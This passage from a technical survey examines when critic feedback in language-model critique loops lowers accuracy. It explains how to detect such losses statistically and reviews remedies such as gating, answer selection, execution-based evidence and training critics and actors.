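The very large losses come from two small models, but size doesn't fully explain the losses. The two 8B critics differ enormously on Adult, and the 70B critic did worse than random on five of the six datasets. The researchers chose these datasets partly because Llama 3.1 8B had done badly on them, so the table can't show how common such losses are. Differences of about 0.005 mean little, because random search varied by that much on Electricity.

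The losses also depend on the size of the search. When Du and colleagues increased it to 250 options and 20 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's losses on Adult and Electricity disappeared and its loss on JM1 shrank to 0.004. They changed both numbers together, so either could be responsible. The same critic did no clear harm in five other searches, including ones for forecasting methods and document retrieval.

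### Random errors and errors in one direction

To find out which mistakes matter, Du and colleagues took a search procedure that worked well and replaced some or all of its choices with bad ones. Replacing all of them with random choices lowered performance by at most 0.005. Always choosing the worst remaining option lowered it by between 0.019 and 0.093, but the drop first exceeded 0.01 only when these worst choices made up 60% to 100% of the total, depending on the dataset.

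A random choice can't lower the best result so far and may raise it, while always choosing weak options uses up rounds for almost no gain. But a search whose choices are all random is the same as the search with no critic, which the good procedure had beaten by only 0.001 to 0.005. Random errors did little harm here partly because they could remove only that small advantage.

The researchers also derived a condition that a critic must meet to be worth having. In a share q of rounds, the critic picks the best of m options, which is worth as much as m random tries. In a share β, it picks something useless, which is worth none. The remaining rounds count as one random try each. Over T rounds, the search gets the equivalent of

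T × [1 + q(m − 1) − β]

random tries on average. The critic can help only if this is more than T, so

q(m − 1) > β.

A round with the critic can be more likely than a random round to improve on the current best only if the extra tries gained from good advice outnumber the tries lost to bad advice.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit, because extra tries are worth less when a single try would probably have succeeded. Suppose half the options are good and half are bad, q and β are both 0.3, and m is 3. The condition holds, since 0.6 is more than 0.3. The chance of finding a good option in one round is

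0.3 × (1 − 0.5³) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 46.25%,

compared with 50% for a random pick. Where improvements are rare, the condition comes closer to marking the true boundary. Du and colleagues couldn't measure q, m or β for a real critic, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict which critics will do harm.

### Filtering out bad advice

Du and colleagues tried to limit the damage with gates, or rules for whether the critic may make the next choice. The simplest gate uses random search for the next choice whenever the critic's last pick fails to improve on the best result. They also trained a detector to recognize harmful feedback using a pick's score, its difference from the current best and the round number.

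The detector's AUROC of 0.982 on picks by real critics is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers labeled a pick harmful only if it failed to improve on the best result, and one of the detector's inputs shows whether it did. With the same three inputs, the detector's AUROC was only 0.76 when it had to recognize bad picks that the researchers had inserted.

In complete searches on six datasets, the critic without a filter finished 0.0054 below random search on average. With the simple gate it finished 0.0005 above, and with the detector 0.0002 below. The accurate detector did no better than the simple gate, and neither beat random search by a meaningful amount. A gate that adjusted its tolerance to how reliable the validation scores seemed did no better than one with a fixed tolerance. On these tasks, the gates removed most of the average harm, but leaving out the critic would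 have worked about as well and required no calls to a language model.

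## How can the harm and its cause be detected?

Du and colleagues could compare every search with and without a critic because they had scored all 96 options beforehand. Most people who run a critique loop have no such scores and have to build the comparison themselves. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because if a token limit explains the loss, there is no need to look for a cause in the critique itself.

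### Score the actor's first answers

The first step is to measure a matched baseline, which is the actor's score without critique in the same software and under the same limits. Every critique loop already produces the answers needed for this, because the actor answers every question before the critic reads anything. Scoring those first answers takes almost no extra work. Chen could have checked Nemotron's doubtful baseline this way without any extra runs.

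Saving the first answers also removes chance disagreements between separate runs. Tang and Lin (2026) avoided them in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* by collecting one first answer per question from each model and continuing from it in three different ways.

The first answers are an imperfect comparison because the actor had only one attempt at them. *DeFAb* (2026) plans a stricter comparison for a set of scientific reasoning problems. Both versions start from a first proposal and allow one revision, but only one includes feedback. Both use the same evidence, limits on calls and output, prompt style and rule for choosing the final answer. The plan also records how many tokens each version uses, since equal limits don't guarantee equal computation.

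The next check counts the missing answers in each version: replies that hit the token limit, replies in which the software found no answer, and refusals. If 12% of the revised answers are missing and the software marks them wrong, they could account for up to 12 percentage points of a drop in accuracy.

Researchers treat missing answers differently. Aneesh and colleagues counted them as wrong. Huang and Zhang left out unreadable replies, then calculated how much this could change the main results in the worst case. Counting them as wrong can make a formatting problem look like a reasoning problem, while leaving them out favors whichever version gives more unreadable replies on hard questions. The safest course is to report both scores and read a few dozen of the unreadable replies. If they contain right answers in an unexpected format, the extraction software is at fault.

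### Compare the answers question by question

The second step is to pair each first answer with its revision. Suppose an actor gets 157 of 198 questions right at first and 121 right after critique. These totals match Chen's percentages for Nemotron on GPQA, but the counts inside the table are invented because Chen doesn't report paired counts.

| | Right after critique | Wrong after critique | Total |
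|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 107 | 50 | 157 |
| Wrong at first | 14 | 27 | 41 |

The disruption rate is 50 out of 157, or 32%, and the recovery rate is 14 out of 41, or 34%. The other 134 answers stayed right or stayed wrong, so they don't affect the difference between the two scores.

### Could the loss be luck?

The third step is McNemar's test, which uses only the 64 answers that switched between right and wrong. If critique made no difference on balance, each of them would be as likely to switch one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

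p = 2 × P(at most 14 heads in 64 tosses) ≈ 0.000007.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for a loss like this. The result is very different on a test with 30 questions. Suppose critique spoils 4 right answers and repairs 1 wrong one, so that the actor falls from 27 right to 24, or from 90% to 80%. Five coins can land in 32 ways, and 6 of those have at most one head, so

p = 2 × 6 / 32 ≈ 0.38.

A split this uneven would happen more than a third of the time by chance. With only five switched answers, even five spoiled and none repaired gives a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A loss on AIME can be statistically significant only if at least six answers switch.

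Percentages based on small counts can mislead. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), full feedback on 200 tasks repaired 5 of 76 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 124 right ones. A version cut to a fifth of the length repaired 1 and spoiled none. Three spoiled answers against none gives p = 0.25, and the paper says the counts don't establish a difference between the two versions. A generic request to review the answer repaired 2 and spoiled 1, for the same final score as the shorter feedback.

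A low p-value doesn't show that the critique is to blame, because a baseline that is 20 points too high will also produce a highly significant loss. The test also assumes that the researcher chose in advance which round to score and counted each question once. Running 50 questions four times gives a more precise result for those 50 questions, but it isn't equivalent to running 200 different questions. Aneesh and colleagues drew eight answers for each chemical reaction, so they grouped the answers by reaction in their tests.

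The number of tasks needed depends on how many answers switch. Let k be the share of answers that switch between right and wrong, and L the true loss, both written as fractions. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 0.05 threshold, a pilot needs roughly

n = 7.85 × k / L²

tasks.

| Share of answers that switch | Loss of 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
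| 10% | 2,000 | 310 | 80 | impossible |
| 20% | 3,900 | 630 | 160 | 40 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 940 | 240 | 60 |

If a fifth of the answers switch, the 50-task pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend will reliably detect only losses of about 18 points or more. GPQA's 198 questions are enough to detect a loss of about 9 points. Detecting a loss of 5 points would take several hundred tasks.

### Change one thing at a time

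If a clear loss remains after these checks, the fourth step is to find its cause by changing only the message to the actor. The tasks, first answers and limits stay the same.

| Message to the actor | Meaning of a loss as large as with the real critique |
|---|---|
| The question alone, for a fresh attempt | The set-up is at fault, or the first score was lucky |
| A neutral request to review the answer | Revising does the harm, whatever the critic writes |
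| The critic's critique of a different question | Extra text does the harm, even when it is irrelevant |
| The critic's verdict without its reasons | The claim of error does the harm |
| Only critiques that a checker found to be true | False criticism is not the cause |
| The actor's own rewording of the critique | The content does the harm, and its style matters little |

A fresh attempt should score about the same as the first answers, since nothing about the task has changed. It also shows how many answers switch by chance.

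The neutral review is the best baseline for judging the critic, because the actor revises in both cases. In Aneesh and colleagues' chemistry experiments, a neutral review did much less damage than a bare claim of error. Vasudev and colleagues ran a similar test with agents, undoing an action without telling the agent why. Qwen scored 53.7% this way, 54.7% when it also saw a message, and 57.0% without a critic. On these figures, the interruption caused the harm and the message added none, although the differences are small.

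Researchers can create irrelevant critiques by swapping critiques between questions, as Kim and colleagues did with their writing tasks. A swapped critique keeps the critic's vocabulary, length and format, but it is also confusing because it addresses the wrong question, so any harm could come from the style or the confusion. To separate the two, researchers can add a second swap, using critiques that the actor itself wrote about other questions. These are just as irrelevant but in a familiar style, so a larger loss with the critic's text would be evidence that its style does harm.

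Tang and Lin's experiment shows that a verdict on its own can lower a model's accuracy. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After each first answer, they told the model that another assistant disagreed and stated the opposite answer, but gave no reasons. When they described the assistant as a specialist, accuracy fell in all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. A large loss can therefore occur without faulty reasoning or any text written by a critic.

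Tang and Lin's experiment also shows how a control can go wrong. They added filler sentences to keep the messages similar in length, but the amount of filler varied. When the specialist's disagreement included an argument, five models changed their answers 12.7 to 35.6 points more often, but the researchers don't treat this as a clean measure of the argument's effect because the filler changed too. In a stricter test, they used no filler and attributed the same two-sentence argument to either a specialist or an anonymous assistant. The specialist label alone raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models.

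Selecting only true critiques takes more work, because someone has to check every statement in them. It also removes every question where the critique calls a right answer wrong, since such a critique can't be true. The neutral review therefore has to use the same remaining questions. The true critiques of right answers either approve them or point out minor faults, such as a missing justification. If right answers still go wrong more often after these critiques than after a neutral review, something other than false criticism must be responsible.

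### Rewording a critique without changing it

Rewording a critique should separate the effects of its style from those of its content, but it is hard to do cleanly. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) tried it in machine translation in *Feedback as an Interface*. Seven open models translated sentences from parliamentary records and critiqued their own and one another's translations. The first translations averaged 83.46 out of 100 on an automatic measure, and one round of feedback lowered the average to 82.13. In a smaller sample, a second attempt without feedback raised the score by 0.39, so the extra attempt alone doesn't explain the loss.

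GPT-OSS 20B then reworded 29,400 of the critiques. It was instructed to change only the presentation and keep the critic's score, main issue and recommendation. Translations revised after short versions of the critiques averaged 83.30, compared with 80.67 after detailed ones. The short versions did better for every model in every translation direction. Changing the presentation therefore moved the average translation score by 2.6 points, about twice the original loss.

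That still doesn't show that a familiar style would help. The short versions contained less detail, so their content changed along with their form. The same model did all the rewording, so the experiment didn't test whether actors do better with critiques in their own words.

Rewording a critique can also do damage. When GPT-OSS 20B reworded critiques while staying close to the original text, the revised translations scored 1.87 points lower than with the original critiques, a larger drop than the 1.33 points the original critiques had caused. A fair test would therefore compare the actor's rewording with an equally thorough rewording by the critic.

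The rewrites also have to preserve the critique's meaning. Two other models checked 84 of them, and a third settled disagreements. The main issue survived in 81, but only 70 passed a stricter check that the meaning was unchanged. Some rewrites made a mild criticism sound severe. An actor could also weaken a criticism by rewording "this step is wrong" as "this step may need checking". The loss might then shrink because the claim is weaker, even if the style makes no difference.

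A loss points to a shift caused by style only if it persists when the critiques are true and shrinks when the actor rewords them without changing their meaning. If the loss persists with true critiques even after rewording, the actor may be receiving sound advice that it can't carry out. Telling these cases apart takes about 630 tasks if rewording cuts the loss from 10 points to 5 and a fifth of the answers differ between the original and reworded critiques.

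The last control pairs critics and actors from both families in every combination, so that differences in general ability cancel. Liu and colleagues' translation experiment covers all 49 pairings of seven models. On average, models did slightly worse with their own feedback (81.40 across seven pairings) than with other models' feedback (about 82.25 across 42 pairings). Mistral 7B accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap, and the three strongest translators did about as well or slightly better with their own feedback. The experiment compares each model with other models rather than one family with another, but the results show no sign of a general penalty for unfamiliar text.

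### Separating revision from solving the problem again

A second pass can also change the score because a different model writes the final answer. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, measured this by having one model draft an answer and another revise it, under four conditions:

- the first model answers alone;
- the second model answers alone, from the same prompt;
- the second model reviews a placeholder with no useful content;
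- the second model reviews the first model's real draft.

The *re-solving effect* is the second model's score when it answers alone minus the first model's score. The *scaffold effect* is the change in the second model's score when it is given the review prompt and the placeholder instead of answering alone. The *content effect* is the further change when the real draft replaces the placeholder. The three effects add up to the full change from the first model's score to the revised one.

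For multiple-choice questions, the placeholder was two generic sentences and an arbitrary answer. For code, it was a program that did nothing. The tests were GPQA and 451 questions from the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), plus 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows accuracy in percent. The three effects, in the order above, are the differences between each score and the one to its left.

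| Test | Draft by | Revised by | First model alone | Second model alone | With placeholder | With real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-5 mini | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| HLE | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-5 mini | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| HLE | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 |
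| Code | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-5 mini | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| Code | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| GPQA | GPT-5 mini | Gemini Flash-Lite | 77.3 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 |
| GPQA | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | 89.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 57.6 |
| HLE | GPT-5 mini | Gemini Flash-Lite | 18.0 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| HLE | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | 41.7 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
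| Code | GPT-5 mini | Gemini Flash-Lite | 59.5 | 52.2 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| Code | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | 43.7 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 51.6 |

In the first six rows, the stronger model revises the weaker one's draft. On GPQA, Gemini Flash's revisions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.3% to 87.4%, but Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered alone, so the draft did not help. None of the four content effects on the multiple-choice tests was statistically significant when the stronger model revised.

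On code, the weaker model's draft lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 3.1 points and Gemini Flash's by 7.9 compared with the placeholder. Gemini Flash solved 127 problems with the placeholder that it failed with the real draft, and only 44 with the real draft that it failed with the placeholder. For GPT-5 mini, the drop grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues think that a poor draft can lead the second model to keep bad choices, such as a fragile way of reading the input.

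The last six rows reverse the roles, and there the drafts help. On code, Gemini Flash's drafts raised GPT-4o mini's score by 25.1 points compared with the placeholder. The study always pairs a Google model with an OpenAI model, so the second model always read text from another family. If unfamiliar text were harmful in itself, the drafts should have hurt scores in both directions. Reversing the roles changed the quality of the draft and the strength of the model revising it.

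The reversed rows also contain the largest drop from the first score. Gemini Flash scored 89.9% on GPQA, but only 57.6% of the answers were right after GPT-4o mini revised them. The score fell because the weaker model wrote the final answers. GPT-4o mini still did better with Gemini Flash's drafts than alone, when it scored 34.3%.

A critic's measured effect on code can be misleading if the baseline used a different scaffold. GPT-5 mini scored 61.1% when asked to write a program and 87.0% when asked to review an empty one. For Gemini Flash, the gap was 42.9 points. An even emptier placeholder worked almost as well, so the gain didn't come from any hint about the problem. Ning and colleagues suggest that the placeholder turned the task into finishing a program, which helped the model handle input and output correctly. Whatever the reason, this change of set-up moved the code scores by more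 than most critics do. Chen's baselines for code probably came from other set-ups, so the difference in set-up may explain some or all of the losses.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Because the models swapped roles, each of the four took every test alone twice with the same prompt, and its two scores on a test never differed by more than 1.6 points.

These numbers don't measure harm from critique, because in an ordinary critique loop the actor writes both the first answer and the revision, and the stronger model only comments. The same subtraction can still measure that harm if a revision prompt with an empty critique replaces the placeholder and the actual critique replaces the real draft. The effect of what the critic wrote is the actor's score with the actual critique minus its score with the empty one.

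### Signs that need no answer key

In everyday use, there is often no answer key. We can still measure how strongly a critique affects the actor, but it is much harder to tell whether the effect is good or bad.

The closest measure to Chen's idea is the likelihood of the revision without the critique. The actor writes a revision, y, after reading the critique. Software then computes how probable the same text would have been if the actor had seen only the question and its first answer:

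ln π(y | x, y₀, c) − ln π(y | x, y₀).

The average of this difference over many revisions estimates the KL divergence between the actor's revisions with and without the critique. Calculating it requires the actor's token probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open model such as Nemotron or GPT-OSS 20B.

A large value may only mean that the actor has started apologizing, so it helps to look at the final answer separately. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions by comparing the log-probability of the model's own answer with that of a suggested answer, before and after the suggestion. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.8 and C a probability of 0.1. The gap between their log-probabilities is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.4 after someone suggests C, the gap falls to about 0.2.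 The model still answers B, but the suggestion has nearly changed its answer. The model may also switch to an option that nobody suggested, so the other options need checking.

The likelihood that a weaker model assigned to a revised answer before the critique can't show whether the revision fixed a mistake or spoiled a correct answer. Even when the model corrects a mistake, the new answer is often one it considered unlikely, since otherwise it might have given that answer first. The nearest evidence comes from *Feedback Friction* (2025), which measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its first answer. Confidence predicted whether the first answer was right, but it was a poor guide to how much feedback would improve accuracy. No published study appears to have tested whether the likelihood of a revision predicts actual harm from critique.

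Another approach is to sample several answers before the critique and see how much they vary, since pushback shifted the answers of Huang and Zhang's models most where their repeated answers were split. But for the three models that a contrary opinion shifted most, about half of the total effect came from moral questions on which all 21 sampled answers had agreed, so agreement doesn't protect an answer from pushback. These questions also had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show which shifts were harmful.

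A handful of samples gives only a rough idea of the spread. Even after 21 identical answers, the chance of a different one could be as high as 13%, and after five it could be as high as 45%. One could also sample several revisions and see whether they agree. Widely scattered revisions would suggest that the critique has replaced an answer with guesses, but no study seems to have checked this sign against real losses either.

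The critic's rate of objections can reveal false alarms if the actor's overall failure rate is roughly known. Let o be the share of answers the critic objects to, and p the share that are wrong. Even if the critic objects to every wrong answer, the remaining objections must concern right ones. The false-alarm rate f is therefore at least

f ≥ (o − p) / (1 − p).

If an actor fails 20 of 100 tasks and the critic objects to 45 of its answers, at least 25 of the 80 right answers (31%) receive a false objection. Vasudev and colleagues' critic interrupted Qwen on at least 78 of 100 questions. Qwen would have answered 58 of the 100 correctly, so the critic must have interrupted it on at least 36 of those. Qwen's score fell in that run, but one example can't show how reliably an objection rate above the failure rate indicates harm. Chen doesn't report how often each critic wrote CONVERGED, so the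 same calculation can't be done for Nemotron.

A low rate of false alarms doesn't guarantee that critique will help. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) found that on hard math problems, more precise reviewers didn't necessarily lead to better final answers, because the solver didn't always use correct criticism.

The rate of changed answers is the easiest sign to measure. Accuracy can't fall by more than this rate, so a critic that changes 3% of answers can lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. A high rate is much less informative, so *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports the overall rate of changes separately from the rates of harmful and beneficial changes, which require an answer key to measure.

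In Tang and Lin's tests, how often a model changed its answers was a poor guide to how its accuracy changed. Describing the disagreeing assistant as a specialist made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each change about 5 more answers per 100. Llama lost 3.8 points of accuracy as a result, while Mistral's loss of 0.9 points was within the noise. Claude Sonnet 4 also changed more answers, with almost no effect on its accuracy. The rate of changed answers has to be compared with a control, because some models change answers without any criticism. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems even after the researchers deleted the pushback.

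To check whether critique has lowered accuracy, a person only has to grade the answers that changed, because an answer that stays the same can't contribute to a loss. Suppose critique changes 60 answers out of 1,000, and a reviewer finds that 40 went from right to wrong, 12 from wrong to right, and 8 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy has fallen by 2.8 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so the loss is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

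## What prevents the harm?

The cheapest remedy is to leave the critic out. If a pilot shows that the actor fails less often than the break-even rate, d / (r + d), critique will probably lower its score. By Chen's accounting, four rounds of critique cost as much as six or seven answers from the actor alone. Other remedies keep the critic and try to make it object to fewer right answers, make the actor abandon fewer of them, or correct more wrong ones.

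### Criticizing fewer right answers

A gate is a rule that decides which answers go to the critic. If it sends a share u of the wrong answers and a share v of the right ones, then

change in accuracy = u × p × r − v × (1 − p) × d.

Suppose an actor fails 20% of its tasks, and the critic repairs half of the wrong answers it sees and spoils a fifth of the right ones. Critiquing every answer lowers accuracy by 6 points. A gate that sends the critic 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones raises accuracy by 4.8 points, while a random gate that sends half of all answers lowers it by 3 points. The gain is probably optimistic, because a gate based on uncertainty will send the right answers that the actor is most likely to abandon.

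Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested gates on 29 open models that revised their own answers without outside information. The gates used only signals available after the first answer. They helped in some settings, but in others one fixed rule for every question worked better. A gate can be useful even when revision already raises accuracy. Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points, but it also made 19.1% of the model's right answers wrong. If the model's accuracy was 50% before revision (an invented figure), a perfect gate would have added almost 10 more points.

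The critic can also act as the gate by approving answers, as it can in Chen's loop. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), a model stopped revising a plan once it judged the plan correct, which kept the number of calls well below the maximum. Accuracy was highest when the model critiqued the same plan several times and the verdict was decided by vote. If a critic wrongly rejects 20% of right answers, rejecting an answer only when at least two of three independent critiques object would cut that to about 10%. Critiques from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, though, so the real reduction would be smaller, and the critic would have to run three times for each answer.

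### Choosing between the original and the revision

A loop can also let the actor revise and decide afterwards which answer to keep. This works only if the selector, the model or rule that makes the choice, is reliable enough. Suppose critique repairs R answers and spoils D, and the selector picks the right one of the two versions in a share s of these cases. The net gain is

s × R − (1 − s) × D,

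which is positive only if s is more than D / (R + D). In the invented example from the previous section, critique repaired 14 answers and spoiled 50, so the selector has to be right more than 78% of the time. A coin toss would cut the loss from 36 answers to 18. A selector that is right 70% of the time would still lose about 5, and one that is right 90% of the time would gain about 8.

Good models don't always reach that level. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged candidate answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. It preferred the right answer in 78.4% of pairs, and about a fifth of the answers it confidently rejected were right. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini preferred the right answer in 69.6% of pairs. Using the critic as the selector is especially risky, because a critic that wrongly objected to an answer will probably prefer the version that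 removes the supposed fault.

Selection can still work well with a strong judge. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), two methods of choosing among a model's answers, one of which used a model as a judge, beat a majority vote over four answers on all three sets of problems. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) added repaired answers to the originals and had the same selector choose from the whole pool. This improved on choosing from the originals alone in many tests, and it sometimes found a right answer when every original was wrong.

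Formal checks allow a stricter rule. *ORSMT* (2026) describes a system that turns written optimization problems into programs and checks them with a logic solver. The system keeps the original program unless a revision passes every required check. It therefore also rejects any good revision that fails a check, which lowers the recovery rate.

### Replacing opinion with evidence

For code, the obvious way to get evidence is to run the program. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which two models, now old, tried to fix 394 faulty Python programs. The models received either test output, warnings from a tool that inspects code without running it, comments that GPT-4o mini wrote in the role of a human expert, or just a request to fix the program. The table shows the percentage of programs repaired in one attempt.

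| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert comments | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| Warnings from code inspection | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Request to fix the program | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Test output | 60.4 | 66.6 |

Test output helped most, but it scored only 3 to 4 points higher than a bare request with no specific feedback. Written comments scored about 7 points lower than that request for each model. A model weaker than either of these wrote the comments, so a stronger critic might have done better. All the programs were faulty to begin with, so the experiment measured only repairs, not how many working programs each kind of feedback would break.

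The ranking also changed in Java. When GPT-4o mini tried to fix 50 programs with logical errors, the bare request did best, but its lead over test output was not statistically significant. Lalonde and colleagues suggest the Java test reports may have been less informative.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a placebo to find out what test results contribute. İşcan gave three very small code models 290 cases in which all eight of their earlier attempts had failed the visible tests, and allowed four more attempts under each condition. A case counted as solved only if a program also passed hidden tests.

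| Shown to the model with the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, fresh attempts | 26 |
| Its failing program | 8 |
| Its failing program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failing program and the test results | 26 |

A model was much less likely to succeed after seeing its own failed program, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions in the prompt make new attempts worse. Test results offset that harm, but the model did no better with them than when it started again. Test results helped more than generic advice, but the reverse was true in a small sample of other tasks. Larger models may make better use of test results. Still, a loop that feeds back failures should be compared with one that discards them.

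Evidence can also improve the critic's feedback. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) studied data cleaning, where a critic's comments made the results worse under all six versions of a text-only prompt. Letting the critic run queries on the data removed the harm. Claude scored 0.814 alone, 0.817 with this critic, and 0.867 when a gate also required evidence for the criticism. Qwen3 did slightly better with the query-running critic than alone, even without the gate. Claude probably needed the gate to stop it from overreacting to minor points, because it agreed with 95.3% of the feedback, while Qwen3 agreed with only about 60%.

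Tests have limits, too. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that running a program doesn't reveal faults that the tests don't cover. *RubricRefine* (2026) points out that when an agent uses tools, a test run is a real action. The agent can't safely check whether a payment is correct by making it.

Running code also takes time. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trained a critic with the results of running programs and cut the number of runs per solved task from 18.6 to 10.7. With this critic, Qwen3-8B scored 3.4 points higher on average than when it was trained alone with test results as the reward. Critics that were only prompted to review the code did worse than Qwen3-8B trained alone.

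### Training the critic

One way to train a critic is to reward it whenever the actor's revision is right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this made the critic cautious, so the actor lost fewer right answers but repaired few additional wrong ones. A larger reward for repairs made the critic aggressive. The actor then repaired more wrong answers, but the critic did not learn to leave right ones alone.

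They therefore trained the critic in two stages while keeping the actor's weights fixed. In the first, the critic earned a reward of 1 when its verdict on the actor's answer was correct and 0 otherwise. This teaches it to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the actor does next. In the second stage, the reward was

(revision is right) + β × (verdict is right) − penalty,

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, β is a fixed weight, and the penalty grows as the critic drifts away from its first-stage behavior. The critic can now learn to give useful advice without forgetting how to judge.

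The actor and critic started from the same Qwen2.5 model. The table compares accuracy without a critic, with a critic that only imitated example critiques, and with the two-stage critic. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Test | Model size | No critic | Imitation-trained critic | Two-stage critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 36.9 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
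| MATH | 7B | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 66.0 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| AQuA | 3B | 50.0 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| AQuA | 7B | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 |

On AQuA, the two imitation-trained critics lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points, and their verdicts were right only 62% and 69% of the time. Two-stage training raised these figures to 70% and 78%, and both critics then improved accuracy. In an early experiment on GSM8K, two-stage training also lowered the disruption rate and raised the recovery rate.

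The benefit shrinks when the actor is strong. A 7B critic raised the score of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 competition problems. For small models, critique and revision was a good use of computing power. With the 7B models, one answer, one critique and one revision scored 58.4% on MATH, while a vote over 12 answers from an actor trained for accuracy scored 56.8%. Training a critic this way requires problems with known answers.

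Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained the critic and actor together. Their starting point was that the value of feedback depends on what the actor learns to do with it. They wrote this as one optimization problem inside another, which is why they call the method "bilevel":

choose φ to maximize U(φ, θ*(φ)).

Here φ stands for the critic's weights, θ*(φ) for the weights of the actor that best uses that critic's feedback, and U for the probability that the revised answer is right. Finding the best actor for every possible critic would be impractical, so the method updates both models together and adds a term that measures how far the current actor falls short of the best one. Kim and colleagues' critic for writing tasks also learned from what an actor did with its feedback, but that actor stayed fixed.

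With Qwen3-1.7B, one revision in the trained loop raised accuracy on the 500 competition problems from 62.4% to 70.2%, compared with 65.6% for an untrained loop. After four revisions, the trained loop was at 70.8% and the untrained one had fallen to 63.3%.

In the results for a smaller Llama model, some right answers became wrong as a side effect. Singh and colleagues report how many wrong answers each version corrected and how much its accuracy rose, and the difference between the two is the number of right answers it made wrong.

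| Version, with Llama-3.2-1B | First answer | After critique | Repaired, % of all problems | Spoiled, % of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained actor and critic | 25.8 | 35.4 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Trained together | 35.2 | 46.6 | 21.2 | 9.8 |

Training doubled the recovery rate, from 16% to 33%, but nearly tripled the disruption rate, from 10% to 28%. The break-even failure rate rose from about 38% to 46%. The higher threshold did no harm because the trained actor failed 65% of the problems at first, but an actor that failed only 30% would lose accuracy with the same recovery and disruption rates. Most of the improvement in the final score came from better first answers.

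Singh and colleagues also trained every combination of a Llama and a Qwen model as actor and critic, which is the crossed design needed to isolate the effect of model family. On competition mathematics, the pairs from the same family scored 48.7% and 44.6%, and the mixed pairs scored 47.9% and 46.8%. The family effect is therefore

½ × (48.7 + 44.6 − 47.9 − 46.8) = −0.7,

so the mixed pairs did very slightly better. They also did slightly better in programming and science. These pairs had trained together, however, and training may have removed a mismatch that would show up between two models fresh from different companies.

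The two-model system scored 5 points higher than a single model with more parameters and took less time to train, 16.5 hours compared with 18.5. It was slower to use, at 9.7 seconds per problem compared with 8.3. A single model trained to act as both actor and critic did about as well as the pair.

### Training the actor

Training the actor can make it less likely to give up a right answer when the critic is wrong. ReCrit, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, bases the reward on both the first answer and the revision:

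| First answer | Revision | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

An ordinary reward would give the same score to an actor that changes a right answer to a wrong one as to an actor that was wrong from the start. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the actor to reconsider, but a larger one made it change right answers more often. During training, each message randomly disagreed with the answer, asked neutrally for a check or expressed support, so the actor couldn't learn to change its answer whenever it was criticized.

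On questions from chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after the message rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4B model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9B model. For the 9B model, Xu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The right-hand columns show percentages of all questions.

| Version | First answer | After the message | Repaired | Spoiled |
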